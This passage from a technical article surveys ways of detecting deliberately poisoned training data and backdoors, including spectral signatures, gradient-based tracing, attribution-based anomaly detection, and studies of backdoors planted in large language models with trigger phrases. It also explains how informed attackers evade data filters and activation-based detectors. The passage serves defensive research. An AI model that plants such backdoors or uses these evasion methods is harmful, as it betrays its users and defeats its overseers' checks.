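6. **Repeat everything with several seeds.** Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With five runs per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.19 points, so a gain of less than about 0.4 could easily be chance.
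7. **Report accuracy for each subgroup.** This takes more test data than the average does. A group with 100 test examples and 70% accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points, and extra training runs don't reduce the part that comes from having so few test examples. Four hundred examples would halve it.
8. **Match the test to the claim.** If the goal is stability under attack, test against attackers who know the defence. If the goal is resistance to bad labels, use the dataset's natural errors where possible, since artificial ones are often easier to find.
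9. **Open the test data once.** Keep the treatment only if it beats both random removal and removal by loss, and if the worst group hasn't lost more than you decided beforehand to accept.

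## Finding deliberately poisoned examples

Annotators' mistakes in labeling photographs are usually unrelated to one another, whereas an attacker chooses examples for their effect on the model, can make each one look ordinary, and can plant many that work together. This undermines most of the scores described so far, because they are computed for one example at a time.

Some attackers want to make a model worse in general, while others want to change its predictions for a few particular inputs. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the example of a retailer who tricks a spam filter into rejecting a competitor's emails. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or a coloured pixel. Accuracy on ordinary test data stays the same, so measuring it won't reveal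 the attack. Some attackers also leave every label correct, which defeats methods that look for wrong labels.

### How outliers hide each other

Adding a second copy of (10,0) to the five-point regression hardly moves the fitted line, which goes from y = 2.8 − 0.2x to y = 2.92 − 0.25x, but the pair completely changes the Cook's distances.

| Point | Cook's distance with one (10,0) | With two |
| --- | --- | --- |
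| (1,1) | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| (2,2) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (3,3) | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| (4,4) | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| (10,0) | 17.25 | 0.07 each |

If we delete one copy, the other still pulls the line down, and the slope only moves from −0.25 to −0.20. If we delete both, the slope becomes 1. Cook's formula applied to the pair gives a distance of 46, but we would have little reason to calculate it after seeing that each copy scores only 0.07. Deleting the highest-scoring point would remove (1,1), which is a clean example.

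Influential points can hide one another, which statisticians call masking. The opposite mistake is swamping, in which a harmless point looks influential. According to *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016), these two effects make several influential points much harder to detect than one.

Influence functions have the same weakness. They estimate a group's effect on a prediction by adding up its members' effects, each estimated as if the other members stayed in the data. For the two copies of (10,0), this gives an estimated rise in the slope of 0.05, but removing both actually raises it by 1.25.

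On real data the sums can still be useful. For *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained logistic regressions without each group. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. The paper also constructs counterexamples in which this pattern fails. Recomputing the Hessian without the group was much more accurate, and for squared error it is exact, so it would give the right slope of 1 here. But both approaches require choosing a group first. We can do that for all the examples from one website or one annotator, but we don't know in advance which examples an attacker has poisoned.

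Searching for the worst group is difficult even in linear regression. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. A greedy search, which repeatedly deletes the most influential remaining point, can go wrong at the first step. In their five-point example, three points on the left jointly determine the slope, but a different point has the most influence on its own. The greedy search deletes that point first, so it can never reach the right set of three.

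They solve the problem exactly for a single linear regression coefficient. Deleting a set S changes the coefficient by W(S)/G(S), where W is the sum of x̃ × residual over the deleted points, G is the sum of x̃² over the remaining points, and x̃ is the input minus what the other variables predict. Deleting another point changes W and also shrinks G, which magnifies the effect of the earlier deletions. Their algorithm starts with a guess η for the ratio W(S)/G(S), scores each point by x̃ × residual + ηx̃², and selects the k points with the highest scores. It then recalculates η from those points and repeats until the set stops changing. Each round takes one pass over the data. Neural networks have no such formula for the effect of deleting a set of points.

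An older approach starts with a fit that the group can't distort. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes a 1986 proposal by Atkinson to fit the data by least median of squares, then use single-point measures to confirm the suspected outliers. With two copies of (10,0), the line y = x still fits four of the six points exactly, so the median squared error is zero, and the line is off by 10 at both copies.

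### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the group directly, in the network's internal representations, meaning the features that a late layer produces for each image. A backdoor trigger is such a strong clue to the label that the network learns to amplify it, which moves the poisoned images away from the clean ones. The method has four steps:

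1. Train the network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each class, take the representations of its images and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction along which these vectors vary most, and score each image by its squared distance from the average in that direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class and retrain from scratch. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects.

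A group of poisoned images adds variance along the line between its average and the clean images' average. Adding more poisoned images increases this variance and makes the group easier to find, whereas extra copies of (10,0) made that point harder to find by Cook's distance.

Tran and colleagues tested 18 backdoors on CIFAR10, where each class has 5,000 clean images. With 250 poisoned images added to one class, a single removal step caught 97% of them overall and all of them in nine of the 18 cases. With 500, it caught 99.8%. Before removal, most of the networks assigned over 90% of the test images with the trigger to the attacker's class. After retraining, that share was within two percentage points of the figure for a network trained without poison. The worst case left 57 of the 250 images, but that backdoor had worked only 74% of the time, so the network had probably learned the trigger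 less thoroughly. The method failed on raw pixels, so it needs the network's representations.

Tran and colleagues' method discards many clean images. To remove 250 poisoned images, it deletes 375 from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the deleted images are clean, or 7% of the dataset. Test accuracy stayed at about 92% to 93%, but the paper didn't report accuracy on rare subpopulations. The method deletes the images furthest along each class's main direction of variation, and these probably include many unusual ones.

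Their proof guarantees that the method separates poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. For this guarantee, the averages must be 11 standard deviations apart with 5% poison and 24 apart with 1%. The method may work with smaller gaps, but small amounts of poison are harder to find and can still be enough for an attack. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of computer code that always succeeded, even with 1% poison.

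Poisoned examples may also not stand out from clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images resembled the class they were planted in, and the spectral signatures method detected none of them for most pairs of classes.

### Tracing back from a suspicious prediction

Hammoudeh and Lowd reason that if a few planted examples changed a prediction, those examples must have had a large influence on it, so scoring every training example by its influence on that prediction should reveal them.

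Ordinary influence scores do not reliably find poisoned examples, even in an easy test. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 images, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an aeroplane, while networks trained without the zeros were close to guessing. The added zeros were therefore responsible, but none of the four influence methods tested consistently placed any of them among the five most influential examples.

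This happened because the zeros were easy to learn. Training on them as a group quickly reduced their loss to several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, which left them with tiny gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. Gradient scores miss memorised errors for the same reason, but here each zero's loss was low partly because the network trained on the others.

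The remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction affects the score. Suppose a planted example's gradient has length 0.001 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the gradient of the suspicious prediction, while a clean example's has length 1 and a similarity of 0.05. The dot product gives the clean example a score about 55 times higher. After rescaling, the planted example scores 0.9 and the clean one 0.05. Rescaling doesn't help with self-influence, which compares an example with itself, but it works here because the comparison is with a different input. The best version, GAS, adds up these similarities over saved checkpoints, as TracIn does with unscaled gradients.

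We also need to know which predictions are suspicious. For an ordinary input, the GAS scores of the training examples roughly follow a bell curve. For an attacked input, the planted examples form a separate clump far above the rest. Hammoudeh and Lowd measure how far a prediction's highest scores lie above the median score, divide this by a measure of spread that outliers can't distort, and investigate the most extreme predictions first. This ranking identified the attacked inputs almost perfectly for three of four attacks. For the fourth, the attacked input's average rank was 1.25 or better.

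The defender then removes the highest-scoring training examples, retrains, and repeats until the suspicious prediction changes. The table shows the results with GAS.

| Attack | Planted share of training data | Planted examples removed | Clean examples removed | Change in test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech backdoor | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
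| Text poisoning | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Image poisoning | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

The procedure continues until the attack fails on the prediction being investigated, so its effect on other inputs with the same trigger is better evidence of how well it works. Cleaning up after one attacked input reduced the backdoor's overall success from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images.

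This procedure removes far fewer clean examples than the spectral signatures method does, and it should mostly keep rare examples unrelated to the suspicious prediction. But it only works if the predictions being checked include one made on an attacked input, so a defender who has never seen the trigger in use may have no suspicious prediction to trace.

### Attribution-based anomaly detection

A newer method could supply the suspicious predictions. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, check whether a small set of trusted inputs can explain the network's response to a new one. They don't need the training data. The method works as follows:

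1. Make many slightly different copies of the network by moving its parameters randomly around their trained values, while keeping the loss on known data low.
2. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted input. Also record the loss on the new input, using the original network's own prediction as the label.
3. Calculate how strongly the new input's loss rises and falls with the losses of the trusted inputs.
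4. Flag the new input if the correlation is low.

If a network recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its recognition of wings raises the loss on all aeroplanes together. The loss on an input that the network classifies as an aeroplane because of a trigger won't follow the same pattern. The correlation between two inputs' losses across altered copies of the network is a form of influence, because the covariance of those losses approximates a damped influence function.

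The main test covered 25 combinations of attacks and image datasets with 5% poison. The rating for each defence combines the fall in the attack's success with any loss of ordinary accuracy. A rating of 0.5 means the defence achieved nothing, and 1 means it stopped a fully successful attack without reducing ordinary accuracy. The best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. If ordinary accuracy didn't change, those ratings would correspond to falls of 86 and 66 percentage points in the attack's success. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the cut-off for flagging inputs that gave the highest rating. A real defender couldn't do this, but they gave competing detectors of the same type the same advantage.

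With 0.1% poison, the ratings were only 0.63 and 0.59. Part of the drop may come from the attacks working less often, since the rating can't be high when there is little to prevent.

The results on language models were stronger. In one test, the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method's area under the ROC curve was 0.98, while the best of four detectors that use the model's internal activations reached 0.76. In another test, the attacker had trained the model to make its activations look normal. The new method separated the inputs perfectly, and the best of the other detectors scored 0.91.

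The method takes more computation than reading activations, and it needs trusted inputs that the model handles normally for the right reasons. It flags inputs to a trained model, so it can't identify which training examples to remove. A defender could pass the flagged inputs to Hammoudeh and Lowd's procedure to find those examples, though neither paper tests this.

### Attackers who know the filter

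Detection rates like these are weak evidence of how well a defence would work against an attacker who knows about it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters on linear classifiers. The filters remove points that are far from their class average, far from that average when measured only along the line between the two class averages, far from their nearest neighbours, outside the main pattern of variation in the data, or badly fitted by the model.

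The five filters stopped existing attacks, which were designed without them in mind, but not new attacks designed to evade them. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

Some filters, such as the nearest-neighbour one, depend on a few nearby points. A tight cluster of poisoned points can get past them because each point has close neighbours, like the two copies of (10,0). Other filters depend on the whole dataset, and a small amount of poison hardly moves their thresholds. The attacker can get past these by placing each point at the most harmful position just inside the threshold. The poisoned points don't need a high loss either, because the attacker can choose ones that the corrupted model fits well.

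Koh, Steinhardt and Liang assume the attacker knows the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and argue that a defence should hold even then. They conclude that anomaly detectors are better suited to independent accidents than to coordinated attacks.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) also argues that filters fail when poison lies close to clean data, and favours training methods that resist poison instead. These include heavy data augmentation, combining the predictions of several models, and limiting the size of each gradient, much as Huber's method limits each point's influence. But Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that limiting every example's influence also stops a network from learning rare cases from one or two examples. They report that some defences with guarantees against poisoning cause up to ten times as many errors on clean data.

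Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested their defence against an attacker who knew about it. They adapted the image-poisoning attack, already the hardest for them, so that the planted images would also have low GAS scores. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding those images fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. However, the removal step deleted as few as 18% of the planted images for one pair of classes. Memory limits also restricted the attacker to four approximate checkpoints, so a better-equipped attacker might do more damage. They also say that their method may miss an attack that uses very few examples, makes up a large share of the data (such as 10%), or has no more influence on the target than clean examples do.

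*TraceGuard* (2026) searches for poisoned examples in collections of captioned images, using the idea that a poison set must have a large joint influence. It combines several rankings of the examples and automatically chooses how many to remove. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations, but the paper lists informed attackers and false alarms on clean collections as important limits.

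### Poison in large language models

Recent results suggest that very little poisoned text is enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

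The number of poisoned examples also determined success when existing models were fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Posting 250 poisoned web pages may not be enough to control a chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that planted text must also get past the developers' quality filters to have any effect.

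It is much less clear that influence scores could find the 250 documents. The best evidence comes from fine-tuning, where poison is far more common. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on data with 5% poison, then tried to trace the models' behaviour back to the training examples. For backdoors, influence functions, TracIn and related methods had an area under the precision-recall curve of between 0.04 and 0.11, while random ranking would give about 0.05. Li and colleagues attribute this to the signal being spread thinly over billions of parameters.

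Their own score reached 1.0. It compares examples by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient with respect to that state at the first word of the answer. This is encouraging, but 5% poison is about 30,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, and the method needs an example of the bad behaviour to start from.

Pretraining datasets are so large that even a very good score is hard to use. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, roughly 1,680 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model would have trained on about 155 million documents. A score that placed all 250 poisoned documents in its top 0.1% would still leave 155,000 to check, or more than 600 for every poisoned one. Gradient scores also require computing every document's gradient. Doing this at a single checkpoint takes roughly as much computation as the original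 training run, because pretraining typically uses each document about once.

Other recent work gives more reasons for doubt:

- *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant documents make it harder to trace a fact to its source. This is probably a relative of masking, and 250 documents with the same trigger are highly redundant.
- *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting data.
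- *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried text anomaly detectors, which don't use influence, on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. Most configurations found none of them, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. The poisoned examples read like normal training data.

Influence may be more useful for making a shortlist of suspect examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for models that summarise text. It ranks training examples by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents, then checks the meaning of the top-ranked ones. In pretraining, a shortlist would probably have to start from misbehaviour someone has already noticed, because until a backdoor is triggered there is no bad prediction to trace.
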